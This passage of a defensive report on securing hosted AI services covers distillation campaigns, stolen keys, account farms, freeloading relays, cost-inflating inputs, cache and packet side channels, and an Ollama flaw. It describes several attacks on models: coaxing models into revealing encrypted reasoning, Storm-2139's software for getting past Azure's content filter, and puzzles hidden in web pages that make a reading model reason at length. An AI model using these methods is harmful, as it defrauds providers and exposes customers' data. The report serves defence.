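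Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests against Gemini at about the same time, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

On 30 September, OpenAI described a different kind of campaign, which targeted the reasoning that its models write before they answer. OpenAI encrypts this reasoning before it leaves the server. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the model into writing out the reasoning by carrying encrypted material from one conversation into another. They neither broke the encryption nor got into a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each. There were 15,000 such users by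 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. It has since fixed the flaw.

Earlier in September, the US National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI had extended the accusation to six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), the agencies say that the companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

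These claims go beyond the public evidence. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and account details, some of which led to individual researchers, but its report doesn't include the records. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the campaign it reported to people working for Moonshot. Johnson notes that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for this and declined to say more "for security reasons".

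The agencies' advisory also contains mistakes. Its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, well after R1. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. These mistakes don't refute the main charge, and the agencies presumably know more than they published, but they make the details hard to rely on.

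China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said they had no basis in fact or law and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge when its R1 paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. The company said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web pages that contained AI-written text. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment but reported no reply.

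Many onlookers found the complaint ironic, since American developers had trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. The headline of *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) included the phrase "How the turn tables". Months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books. Anthropic also used the campaigns to argue that the United States should keep restricting chip exports to China, a position in which it has a commercial interest.

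These objections affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves and are a reason to want better evidence, but they don't show that the fake accounts were imaginary. Both sides agree that distillation itself is legitimate, so the dispute is about false identities and broken terms of service. The law on that is unsettled. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls for trade restrictions and then sanctions, arguing that technical defences leave a copier who fails almost no worse off. But it concedes that nobody has established whether systematically collected outputs count as trade secrets.

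### Whether the answers carry the ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) raised doubts about how much a copier gains. Gudibande, Wallace and other researchers trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But in tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models showed little or no improvement on tasks that the training examples hadn't covered. They had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. Imitating a single narrow skill worked much better.

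That result probably still holds for the case tested, small models trained on a wide mix of chat. It is a poor guide to the recent campaigns, which targeted particular skills and, where possible, the reasoning behind the answers. DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025) shows how well this can work. The company trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on solutions written by R1, and that model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The same base model reached 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it only by reinforcement learning (practice with automatic rewards for right answers).

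Anthropic ran a similar comparison, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while one that saw only summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the score by 8.6 points, but a copier can still do well from summaries alone.

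Defences against distillation may do less to stop a serious copier than tests suggest. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, when a copier could still train the model further. When they added reinforcement learning, some defences that had looked effective failed. Student models trained on material easily available from current APIs improved as much as those trained on the complete hidden reasoning.

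OpenAI found that student models given exact reasoning still did better after what it calls lightweight reinforcement learning. The two findings may differ because the students received different amounts of further training. If so, hiding the reasoning will hinder a copier with little computing power more than the companies in the advisory, whose business is training large models.

The volume of copied text isn't enough to determine how much the named companies gained. A few billion copied tokens seem trivial next to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. But DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to train the smaller models in its R1 report, and Anthropic's count for the three companies is twenty times that. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure what any one campaign added.

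### Controls and their cost to honest users

| Control | What a copier can still get | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Return no log-probabilities | Answers, which are enough to train a student | No direct view of the model's confidence; harder audits |
| Hide or summarise reasoning | Answers, and often enough to rebuild approximate reasoning | Harder to see why an agent is going wrong |
| Tie reasoning to one conversation and account | The same | Changes to software that edits earlier messages; sometimes more tokens |
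| Detect and ban campaigns | Whatever small or well-disguised campaigns collect | Some wrongly blocked requests; more monitoring |
| Alter answers to suspected copiers | Good answers, if they test for tampering | Worse answers without warning, for anyone wrongly suspected |

The strongest published results concern reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that the company's defences reduced the data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) explains that Anthropic made this estimate itself, from the reasoning tokens that known copiers were extracting, so it may leave out copiers Anthropic hasn't noticed. Anthropic also says that no highly sophisticated and persistent attacker has yet tested the full set of defences, and that it doesn't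 know how long the effect will last.

Even the full 99% reduction might leave a useful amount of data. If exchanges fell by that much in campaigns the size of February's, about 160,000 would remain, roughly the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

OpenAI followed on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran this test itself, and it measures leaks of exact reasoning, which Javaheri and colleagues think a copier does not need. OpenAI now also scans the text a model sends to tools, since the model could leak its reasoning there.

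OpenAI's API now drops a model's earlier reasoning if the customer has edited the conversation before it, which serves the same purpose as Anthropic's check on edited histories. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, legitimate programs also make such edits, for example to shorten a long conversation or add a tool halfway through. Developers have to rewrite these programs or accept that the model loses its earlier reasoning, which can considerably increase the number of tokens they pay for. Anthropic first applied its check to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and extended it to all accounts only on its two newest models. On some models, it also allows reasoning to be reused only by the account that produced it or a linked one, so someone who replaces a banned account can't use the reasoning collected with the old one. The same rule protects customers who accidentally publish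 a transcript.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. An agent's reasoning often gives the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, and a company that can't read it may notice only after the agent has deleted something. This is the most serious drawback of hiding reasoning, and it affects the customers who supervise their agents most carefully. A readable summary helps, but it can omit the sentence that would have revealed the problem.

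Detecting a copying campaign requires looking at many accounts together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt looks harmless by itself, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The US agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate, though a start-up's accounts might show similar patterns on its launch day. The agencies also want providers to compare records with cloud companies and resellers. This would reveal campaigns spread across several services, but it would also pass information about innocent customers between firms.

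Anthropic says its two-stage classifier for reasoning extraction wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. A developer who sends 100,000 requests a month could still have up to 100 blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, though Radar Digital notes that honest developers pay too.

Anthropic says it has also given up income by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. Copiers pay the provider until it bans them, so a provider short of money has a reason not to look hard for them.

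The agencies' most questionable recommendation is to "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers to make the data they collect less useful. The agencies themselves report that these companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A customer wrongly suspected of copying probably doesn't, and may act on a wrong answer without knowing it was altered. An error message at least lets the customer complain. Secretly altering answers is also dishonest, because the customer pays for one model's answers and gets something else. An operator that suspects copying should openly refuse requests, or slow the account down and tell its owner why.

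These measures do little to protect the picture firm's house style. A rival could probably train a passable adapter on a few dozen of its pictures, and one customer could buy that many in an afternoon without looking unusual. The firm can keep the adapter file and the original illustrations on its own servers and forbid copying in its terms, but it should assume that anyone who wants to imitate the style can do so.

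## Controlling accounts, keys and costs

Someone who wants to use a model for free can target an account instead of the model or its screening. A hosted service usually checks a key or login to decide which requests to run and whom to bill, so anyone with a working key or login can get answers. The key's owner pays for them, or the operator does if the account is free.

### Stolen keys

An API key is a long random string that a customer's program sends with every request. Nobody can guess an Azure key, which has 52 characters according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen keys. But developers sometimes publish source code that contains a key, and thieves run software that searches public code for keys. A key inside a web page or phone app is just as exposed, so the travel company should keep its key on its own server.

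Careful customers can lose keys too. Lee describes an attack in March 2026 that hid password-stealing software in LiteLLM, a popular program for routing requests to language models, and in Trivy, a security scanner. Lee also cites a campaign in which attackers first exploited a credential nine minutes after obtaining it.

Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* lists three recent losses from stolen AI access: nearly $1 million for one organisation, $600,000 for another and $25,000 for a software architect. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled a growing number of such cases, which it blames partly on services that let usage grow without limit by default. Both companies sell security products and have reason to publicise the largest losses, so these figures don't show what a typical theft costs.

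### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' keys to make prohibited images on its Azure service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. In December, it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. In February 2025, Microsoft named four people, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a network it tracks as Storm-2139 (*Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, 2025).

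Microsoft alleges that some members of the group wrote the tools, others supplied them to customers, often in paid tiers, and the customers made the pictures, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. A customer typed a prompt into a program called de3u, which sent it to a relay (a server that passes requests on). The relay added a stolen key and its owner's account details and forwarded the request to Azure, which treated it as coming from a legitimate customer. Microsoft says the group made thousands of harmful images this way. It doesn't know exactly how the group obtained all the keys.

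The software also told users when Azure's filter had rejected a prompt, and tried to stop Azure from rewording prompts to make them safer. These features helped users learn which requests would get through. Any suspension for forbidden pictures would have applied to the company whose key they were using. Three of the users Microsoft traced had apparently made nothing forbidden, so they may have wanted only free access.

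The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the scheme (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). Some members of the scheme then blamed one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* credits the seizure with cutting off the group's income. Its entry on the case mentions no arrests or judgment, although entries on other cases report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt. The seizure clearly disrupted the network, but there is no public sign that anyone has gone to prison or paid damages.

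An operator can make stolen keys less useful by letting customers restrict each key to particular models, features and internet addresses. If the travel company's key works only for text and only from the company's own server, a thief who copies it can't use it to make pictures.

### Free accounts made in bulk

Free accounts are worth less than stolen keys but are easier to get. In *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, Dekker (2026) analysed a tool that creates free Amazon accounts in bulk. The accounts give access to Kiro, an Amazon programming tool that uses Claude. The sign-up tool registers accounts without a browser, reads the confirmation codes from mailboxes its user controls, and can connect through household internet addresses so that the accounts seem unrelated.

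Amazon's sign-in page runs a script that collects details of the visitor's device and behaviour to detect bots. The tool invents these details. Amazon encrypts them, but the encryption key is in a script that every visitor downloads, so the encryption can't prove that a real browser sent the data. The details can still help detect bots, because forgers make mistakes. The version of the tool that Dekker examined gave every invented device the same time zone, which would look odd on a connection from another continent.

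The same tool then acts as a relay, putting the accounts behind a single API, picking one for each request and forwarding the request as though it came from Kiro. Each account has a small allowance, but together they behave like one large paid account. Sellers on Telegram offer this access at 6% of Anthropic's price, and some advertise it to buyers who want answers for distillation.

Promotional credits also supply the same market. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes Poison Claude, a discount service that exploits offers such as a $100 credit for new customers of Amazon's model service. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that the service had nearly 900 active users, which Okta could see because the operators had made a configuration error. A second service claimed to use start-up credits, which reach $100,000 at Anthropic and $350,000 at Google.

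The size of the credit largely determines how much effort a fraudster will put in. *Protecting against token theft*, by Vercel, a web-hosting company that sells a bot check, discusses resale at 5 to 10% of the list price. At that rate a $100 credit brings in $5 to $10, so a sign-up step that costs the fraudster more than $10 per account makes the fraud unprofitable. A $100,000 credit brings in $5,000 to $10,000, which could pay for a shell company and forged papers. The picture firm's free allowance of a few pictures a day is worth very little, but a bot can still farm it profitably if creating an account costs nothing.

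Legal action against sellers of fraudulent accounts can help for a while, though few operators could afford it. Storm-1152, a group based in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. When Microsoft seized its websites in December 2023, sign-up traffic fell by about 60%, close to the share of sign-ups that Microsoft or its partners later identified as abusive. The group tried to rebuild, and Microsoft went back to court in July 2024.

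### Free chat products turned into APIs

Some developers have written software that turns a free chat page into an API for other programs. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 such projects on GitHub. They traced 1,588 paths through the code, each leading from an incoming request to a free service and back, and counted 64 services that the projects used. Just over half of the projects could use the free web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT.

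Of the 513 projects, 93.0% dated from 2026. Developers created 41 in July, 78 in August, 91 in September and 84 in October. The growth is probably real, but the figures may exaggerate it if older projects have disappeared from GitHub. The median project had one star (GitHub's equivalent of a like), while the ten most popular had 89.0% of all stars. Stars don't measure use, but an operator that learns to recognise the traffic of a few popular projects may catch a large share of the abuse. Ninety projects shared code with others, so one detection rule may catch several.

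On 83.2% of the code paths, the software sends the same kind of request that the service's own page or app would send, without opening either. On 19.1%, it can choose or rotate among several accounts. This figure doesn't measure traffic, so it doesn't show how much of the abuse relies on rotation. Rotation is still a serious problem for per-account limits, because no single account has to exceed its allowance. One project doesn't need accounts, because it uses the access that ChatGPT gives to people who haven't logged in.

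Hou and colleagues found terms of service for 62 of the services. Of these, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved, but only 35 restricted using several accounts or claiming free offers repeatedly. Clear terms don't stop anyone by themselves, but they make closing an account easier to justify.

A company can be a target even if it doesn't think of itself as offering AI. Vercel describes Chipotlai Max, a coding assistant that runs on the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. Its developers invited others to do the same with the chatbots of Target and Starbucks. Users of such software log in to the relay, not to the restaurant's site, so checking for bots only at the start of a session is not enough. Vercel recommends checking every call before the model runs, so that a blocked request costs nothing. However, Vercel warns in its documentation that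 a plain bot check also blocks legitimate agents, such as an assistant looking something up for its user.

The travel company can also make its assistant less attractive to freeloaders. If it limits answers to 800 tokens and refuses questions unrelated to travel, customers will hardly notice, but the assistant will be nearly useless for programming.

### Inputs that waste computation

Some attackers only want to make the service slow or expensive to run. In 2021 researchers described sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. In their tests, these inputs increased energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. One method against language models is to send unusual strings that break into many tokens. A thousand characters of ordinary English make about 250 tokens, but the same length of odd symbols can make several times as many. An operator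 therefore has to measure input in tokens rather than characters.

Other inputs keep the answer from ending. A language model stops when it picks a special end token. If the chance of picking it were the same at every step, q, the average length of an answer would be

1 / q tokens.

If q, the chance that the model ends its answer at each token, is 1 in 500, answers average 500 tokens. An input that lowers q to 1 in 10,000 raises the average to 10,000 tokens, unless the service stops the answer first. Engorgio, a 2025 attack, uses a model's weights to search for prompts that make the end token unlikely. ThinkTrap, a 2026 attack, prolongs a model's reasoning with only black-box access.

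OverThink, also from 2025, describes an attack that doesn't require an account. The attacker hides a puzzle in a web page that someone else's model will read, and the model spends a long time solving it before answering the user's question. The attack slowed early reasoning models by up to 18 times on one set of questions and up to 46 times on another. The user may still get a correct answer and notice only the delay. If an answer normally takes 500 reasoning tokens, a 46-fold increase brings it to 23,000. At $10 per million tokens, the cost rises from half a cent to 23 cents with no increase in the number of requests.

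These attacks matter less for generating pictures, because a diffusion model usually runs a fixed number of passes whatever the prompt. The picture firm's captions are more exposed. Zhou and colleagues found little research on availability and cost. However, a hard limit on output works against all attacks that prolong an answer, because it doesn't depend on recognising malicious inputs.

### Limits on tokens and money

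Many services limit the number of requests per minute, but this says little about cost. Suppose an account may send 60 requests a minute, each request produces 8,000 output tokens, and output costs $10 per million tokens. Then

60 × 8,000 = 480,000 tokens a minute,

480,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $4.80 a minute,

$4.80 × 1,440 minutes = $6,912 a day.

The same limit of 60 requests permits very different bills:

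| Output tokens per request | Price per million | Cost per minute | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $10 | $0.12 | $173 |
| 800 | $10 | $0.48 | $691 |
| 8,000 | $10 | $4.80 | $6,912 |
| 8,000 | $50 | $24.00 | $34,560 |

The last row uses the September 2026 price of output from GPT-6 Astra. At $6,912 a day, a thief would need almost three months to run up the $600,000 loss that Okta reports. Either the theft went unnoticed for a long time or the account had a much higher limit.

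The operator should therefore limit requests, tokens and spending. The request limit protects the gateway from floods of tiny requests. The token limit protects the processors and has to include any hidden reasoning. The spending limit is needed because the same number of tokens can cost far more on one model than on another. The picture firm can count processor time rather than pictures, because a picture 2,048 pixels square has four times as many pixels as one 1,024 pixels square.

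A money limit can fail if the service adds up the cost only after each answer. Suppose an account has $1 left and sends 1,000 requests at once, each of which could cost 8 cents. All of them pass the check, and the bill can reach $80. The service should instead reserve the highest possible cost before it starts a request, and admit the request only if

spent + reserved + (input tokens × input price) + (maximum output tokens × output price) ≤ limit.

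In the example, the service admits twelve requests, ignoring the cost of input. As each one finishes, it charges the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation. Honest customers may have to wait even though their short answers would have fitted within the limit.

The period a spending limit covers also matters. At $4.80 a minute, a thief would use up a $5,000 monthly limit in about 17 hours, and the customer would have no service for the rest of the month. Adding a $200 daily limit would stop the thief after about 42 minutes and let the customer start again the next day.

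Limits on each account don't protect a free service from an account farm. A thousand free accounts with a limit of $1 a day each can cost $1,000 a day, so the picture firm also needs a limit on all free use combined. But an attacker can then use up this shared budget and lock out everyone else. The firm can reduce this risk by reserving part of the budget for accounts more than a few weeks old, although honest new users will then be the first to lose access.

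### What to ask of customers

Spending caps should come first, because they limit the damage from every kind of abuse and require no personal information. Their main drawback is that they can stop a customer's service when it is busiest, such as when the travel company runs a sale. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the cap give the customer time to raise it. The operator should set a low cap by default, even though it earns more from customers who never set one.

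Prepaid credit limits a customer's loss to the money already in the account, unless the customer turns on automatic top-ups. It also makes account farms more expensive. But it excludes people who have no bank card or can't pay in advance, and a card payment usually reveals the customer's name. Thieves can also pay with stolen cards.

Short-lived keys expire after a period such as an hour, so a key found in last year's code is worthless. They give less protection against a fast thief. A thief who starts using a one-hour key after nine minutes still has 51 minutes, enough to spend about $245 at the rate above. The customer's program also needs another credential to obtain new keys, and a thief on the same machine may steal that too. Microsoft advises customers with live services to move from keys to its identity system, or to replace their keys regularly. This takes away almost no privacy but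 makes a beginner's first hour with the service harder.

Identity checks range from confirming a phone number to asking for a passport. They stop low-cost account farms but not organised fraud. The law blog internetcases reports Microsoft's allegation that two people created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to access its code-signing service, which requires proof of identity. Collecting passports also creates a store of documents that thieves may target, shuts out people without identity documents, and discourages people who want to ask anonymously about an illness or a violent partner.

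Most people who go through these checks are honest. Hou and colleagues cite an analysis by the payment company Stripe, which suspected 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies of abusing multiple accounts. If that figure is about right, checking every newcomer inconveniences twelve or thirteen other people for each suspect. The picture firm can reasonably skip identity checks for a few free pictures and require them for large credits.

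Linking related accounts is the control best suited to countering rotation. The operator looks for accounts that share a device, a payment card, an internet address or a pattern of use. It has to collect and keep these details about everyone, which makes linking the most intrusive of these controls after identity checks. Linking also groups unrelated people by mistake, because a whole university may share one internet address. The operator can make linked accounts share one free allowance until somebody asks for a review, instead of banning them. A family would then get fewer free pictures but keep its accounts.

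A developer that builds on another company's model may have to use some of these controls. Microsoft's code of conduct, as quoted in its complaint, requires customers to take measures to detect fraudulent behaviour during sign-up and later use.

### Warning signs in usage logs

To detect abuse, the operator has to record each request's account, time, IP address, model, cost, and number of input, output and reasoning tokens. The log should identify each key by a short label instead of containing the full key, which an attacker could steal.

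| Sign | Possible abuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A key suddenly works from a new network, or for a model its owner never used | Stolen key | The customer moved servers or launched a product |
| Requests arrive at even intervals, day and night | Bot or relay | A scheduled job |
| One account stops at its limit and a similar one starts seconds later | Account rotation | Colleagues sharing a task |
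| Many new accounts share a device or address | Account farm | A school class |
| One account asks about unrelated subjects in many languages at the same moment | Relay with many customers | A large company's shared account |
| A first message contains a whole earlier conversation, or describes tools the product doesn't have | Chat page turned into an API | A user who pasted in a transcript |
| Answers start to reach the maximum length while the number of requests stays level | Inputs that prolong answers | A new task, such as writing reports |
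| Reasoning tokens jump whenever the model reads a certain page | Hidden puzzle | A difficult document |

Pasted conversations are a sign of freeloading because the software often rewrites its requests to fit the chat page. On half of the paths that Hou and colleagues traced, it rebuilt the prompt or the conversation history for this purpose. On 210 paths it also made the model write tool calls as text, which a restaurant's support assistant would have no reason to do.

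Several signs together are much stronger evidence than one, since each has an ordinary explanation. If the evidence is weak, the operator can lower the account's limit and ask its owner what changed. But the operator should disable a key that has clearly been stolen before contacting its owner, because waiting for a reply could cost thousands of dollars. According to Okta, some AI providers already log affected users out automatically and remove their stored payment cards.

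## Separating customers and securing the serving software

Customers with valid keys and well-run accounts can still learn about one another because their requests share machines, memory and software. Sometimes they can do this just by measuring how long a reply takes. In other cases, a flaw in the serving software lets a stranger read other people's conversations.

### What response times reveal

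Before a language model writes its first token, it computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every token in the prompt. Both depend only on that token and the ones before it, so prompts that begin the same way produce the same keys and values for that beginning. Serving software stores these intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache so it can reuse them.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how the software finds a stored beginning. It cuts the prompt into blocks of equal length and computes a hash for each block from its text and the hash before it:

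h₀ = H(block 0), h₁ = H(h₀, block 1), h₂ = H(h₁, block 2), …

Two prompts can share stored results up to the first block where they differ. The formula does not include the sender, so one customer's request can reuse results stored for another customer's request.

Reuse doesn't show anyone the other customer's text, but the shorter wait reveals that somebody recently sent the same beginning. Suppose several law firms use the same drafting program, which starts each prompt with a client's name and continues with 4,000 tokens of standard instructions. An employee at one firm wants to know whom the other firms represent and sends three prompts. The times here are invented:

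| Start of the prompt | Time to first token |
|---|---|
| Acme, then the instructions | 0.92 seconds |
| Birchwood, then the instructions | 0.31 seconds |
| Cedar, then the instructions | 0.89 seconds |

Some other firm has probably been working for Birchwood within the last few minutes, though the employee can't tell which one from the times. The employee can reliably test each name only once, because the test prompt itself goes into the cache. If the program put the name after the instructions, all three prompts would reuse the cached instructions and the times would hardly differ.

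### The 2024 audit and what changed

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching shared between accounts in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters. The researchers compared response times for 250 of the second account's prompts with those for 250 prompts that matched nothing sent earlier. They counted a difference as caching only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

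A timing test detected prompt caching at 8 providers. At 7 of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), unrelated customers shared the cache, although at OpenAI and Azure this affected only an embedding model. The eighth, Anthropic, shared caches only within a customer's organization. The test missed DeepSeek, which also cached prompts but separately for each user, so 8 is a minimum.

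Confirming a guessed prompt is much easier than recovering an unknown one. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts one token at a time and failed. They couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token, and a single wrong token spoils every later guess.

Attacks have worked better in controlled settings. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists one called EarlyBird that succeeded 89% of the time with about 113 requests per token. At that rate, recovering a 200-token message would take about 22,600 requests. Gu and colleagues doubt that this attack threatens real services, because the test had no network delays, and the attacker could clear the cache between measurements and knew what kind of prompts to expect.

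Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or documenting their policies. OpenAI fixed its embedding model and now states that organizations never share caches. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the same rule and adds that workspaces, which are subdivisions of a customer's account, also have separate caches, except on Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock.

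### When many customers use one key

Separating organizations does not protect people who reach the provider through the same organization from one another. A reseller typically forwards all its users' requests with its own key, so the provider sees a single customer.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether one account could detect another's prompts through OpenRouter, a large reseller, in late 2025. When he used OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly, it could not. Through OpenRouter's default mode, it could at all three, though only 4.8% of attempts at OpenAI succeeded. The leak disappeared when each customer supplied their own provider key.

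*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a neater test that doesn't require timing responses, because many providers report how many input tokens came from the cache. Two accounts, Alice and Bob, send four requests. P is a long random text and P′ is an unrelated one.

| Request | Cached tokens if the cache leaks | Cached tokens if it is separate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sends P | 0 | 0 |
| Bob sends P | 1,408 | 0 |
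| Alice sends P again | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| Bob sends P′ | 0 | 0 |

The third request confirms that the cache is working, since a broken cache would otherwise look secure. The fourth confirms that the service doesn't report cached tokens for every request.

Sun and colleagues tested five open-source gateways, which are programs for reselling or sharing model access. None gave each customer a separate provider key by default, and all five leaked when customers shared a key, with both OpenAI and Anthropic as providers. On OpenRouter, they found leaks for 12 of 28 popular models and no leak for one model on the route they tested. For the other 15, they either ran no test or could not reach a conclusion.

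Researchers also recovered a hidden eight-word sequence on one live route, but each word came from a known list of four. The whole sequence held 16 bits, slightly less than it takes to pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. The result shows that step-by-step recovery can work on a real service, but it is weak evidence of how fast recovery would be against ordinary text.

The travel company is in the reseller's position, since all its travellers reach OpenAI through one API key. The travellers can't see the token counts or choose how the prompt begins, which makes probing hard, and the company can prevent most of it with little effort. On recent models, OpenAI lets a developer attach a different cache key to each customer's requests and says this helps prevent probing. Fahey warns that on older models the cache key only influences which machine handles a request, so customers may still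 share a cache.

With separate keys, the model has to process the 2,000-token system prompt again for each traveller. At September's prices for GPT-6 Astra, storing the prompt costs 2.5 cents, while reusing a stored copy costs 0.2, so the cost of the first exchange rises from 5.2 cents to 7.5. The company could instead tell OpenAI to cache nothing after the system prompt. Travellers would then share the cached system prompt, and their booking records would never enter the cache. Long conversations would cost more, because the model couldn't reuse earlier turns.

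### What packet sizes reveal

Someone on the same Wi-Fi network as a user, or at the user's internet provider, can't read encrypted traffic but can see the size of each packet. Chat services usually stream a reply as the model writes it, and if each packet carries one token, the packet's size reveals the token's length.

For example, "You should see a doctor" produces token lengths of 3, 7, 4, 2 and 7 characters if each word is one token that includes the space before it. "You should ask a lawyer" produces the same lengths, so the observer has to guess which sentence is more likely. *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) describes training a language model to guess the sentence from the lengths. According to Zhou and colleagues, the attack reconstructed 29% of responses from commercial assistants and identified the topic of 55%.

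The obvious remedy is to add random filler to each token. *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested this on a model hosted by Microsoft, with an attack that used packet sizes and timing to infer sensitive information about a conversation. The attack scored 97.5% without filler, on the precision-recall measure that Lee used for abuse detection, and lower with it. *Whisper Leak* judges that the remaining leakage is probably impractical to exploit for now, though the timing and total amount of data still reveal some information.

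Two other fixes are also incomplete. Services can send several tokens in one packet, but *NetEcho* (2025) notes that the observer still learns their total length. Services can also pad every token to the same size, but this fails with speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together. More drafted tokens pass the check when the text is predictable, so the number of tokens per packet varies with the content. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports using this variation to identify prompts and responses with over 50% accuracy despite padding.

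Hiding sizes takes little bandwidth. Padding an 800-token answer to 32 bytes per token makes it about 26 kilobytes, less than most photographs. Hiding the timing as well makes the service somewhat less responsive. A server could send packets of equal size every quarter of a second, which would conceal everything except the total length. The picture firm's captions are short enough to send whole.

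### Model servers open to the internet

Many leaks happen because someone has put a model server on the internet without a password, so attackers need no clever measurement. Ollama is a popular program for running language models. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) describes it as a way to run them locally instead of in the cloud, which may explain why some of its most powerful functions require no login.

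In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in Ollama with a severity of 9.1 out of 10. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) estimates that the flaw could affect 300,000 servers, but nobody has reported how many attackers have used it.

The flaw is in the code that reads GGUF model files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, explains that an attacker can upload a file whose header lists a table as larger than the file itself. When Ollama converts the table to a smaller format, it reads past the end of the data and copies whatever is next in the server's memory into the new model. The attacker then uses another Ollama function to send the model to their own server.

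According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, the stolen memory may include API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. Neither of the two functions requires a login, so a stranger could read customers' private prompts without running any code on the server.

According to NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, Ollama fixed the Bleeding Llama flaw in version 0.17.1, released on 25 February, more than two months before the flaw was disclosed. Operators who installed updates promptly were therefore protected from it before it became public. But NewMaxx also reports flaws in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows that had no fix on 10 May, and advises turning the updater off and updating by hand.

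Hiding the server behind a gateway would have protected operators during the months before the repair. The picture firm's customers only need to send prompts and receive pictures or captions, so the gateway should refuse requests to build, copy or publish a model, even from a customer with a valid key.

### Platforms that run customers' own models

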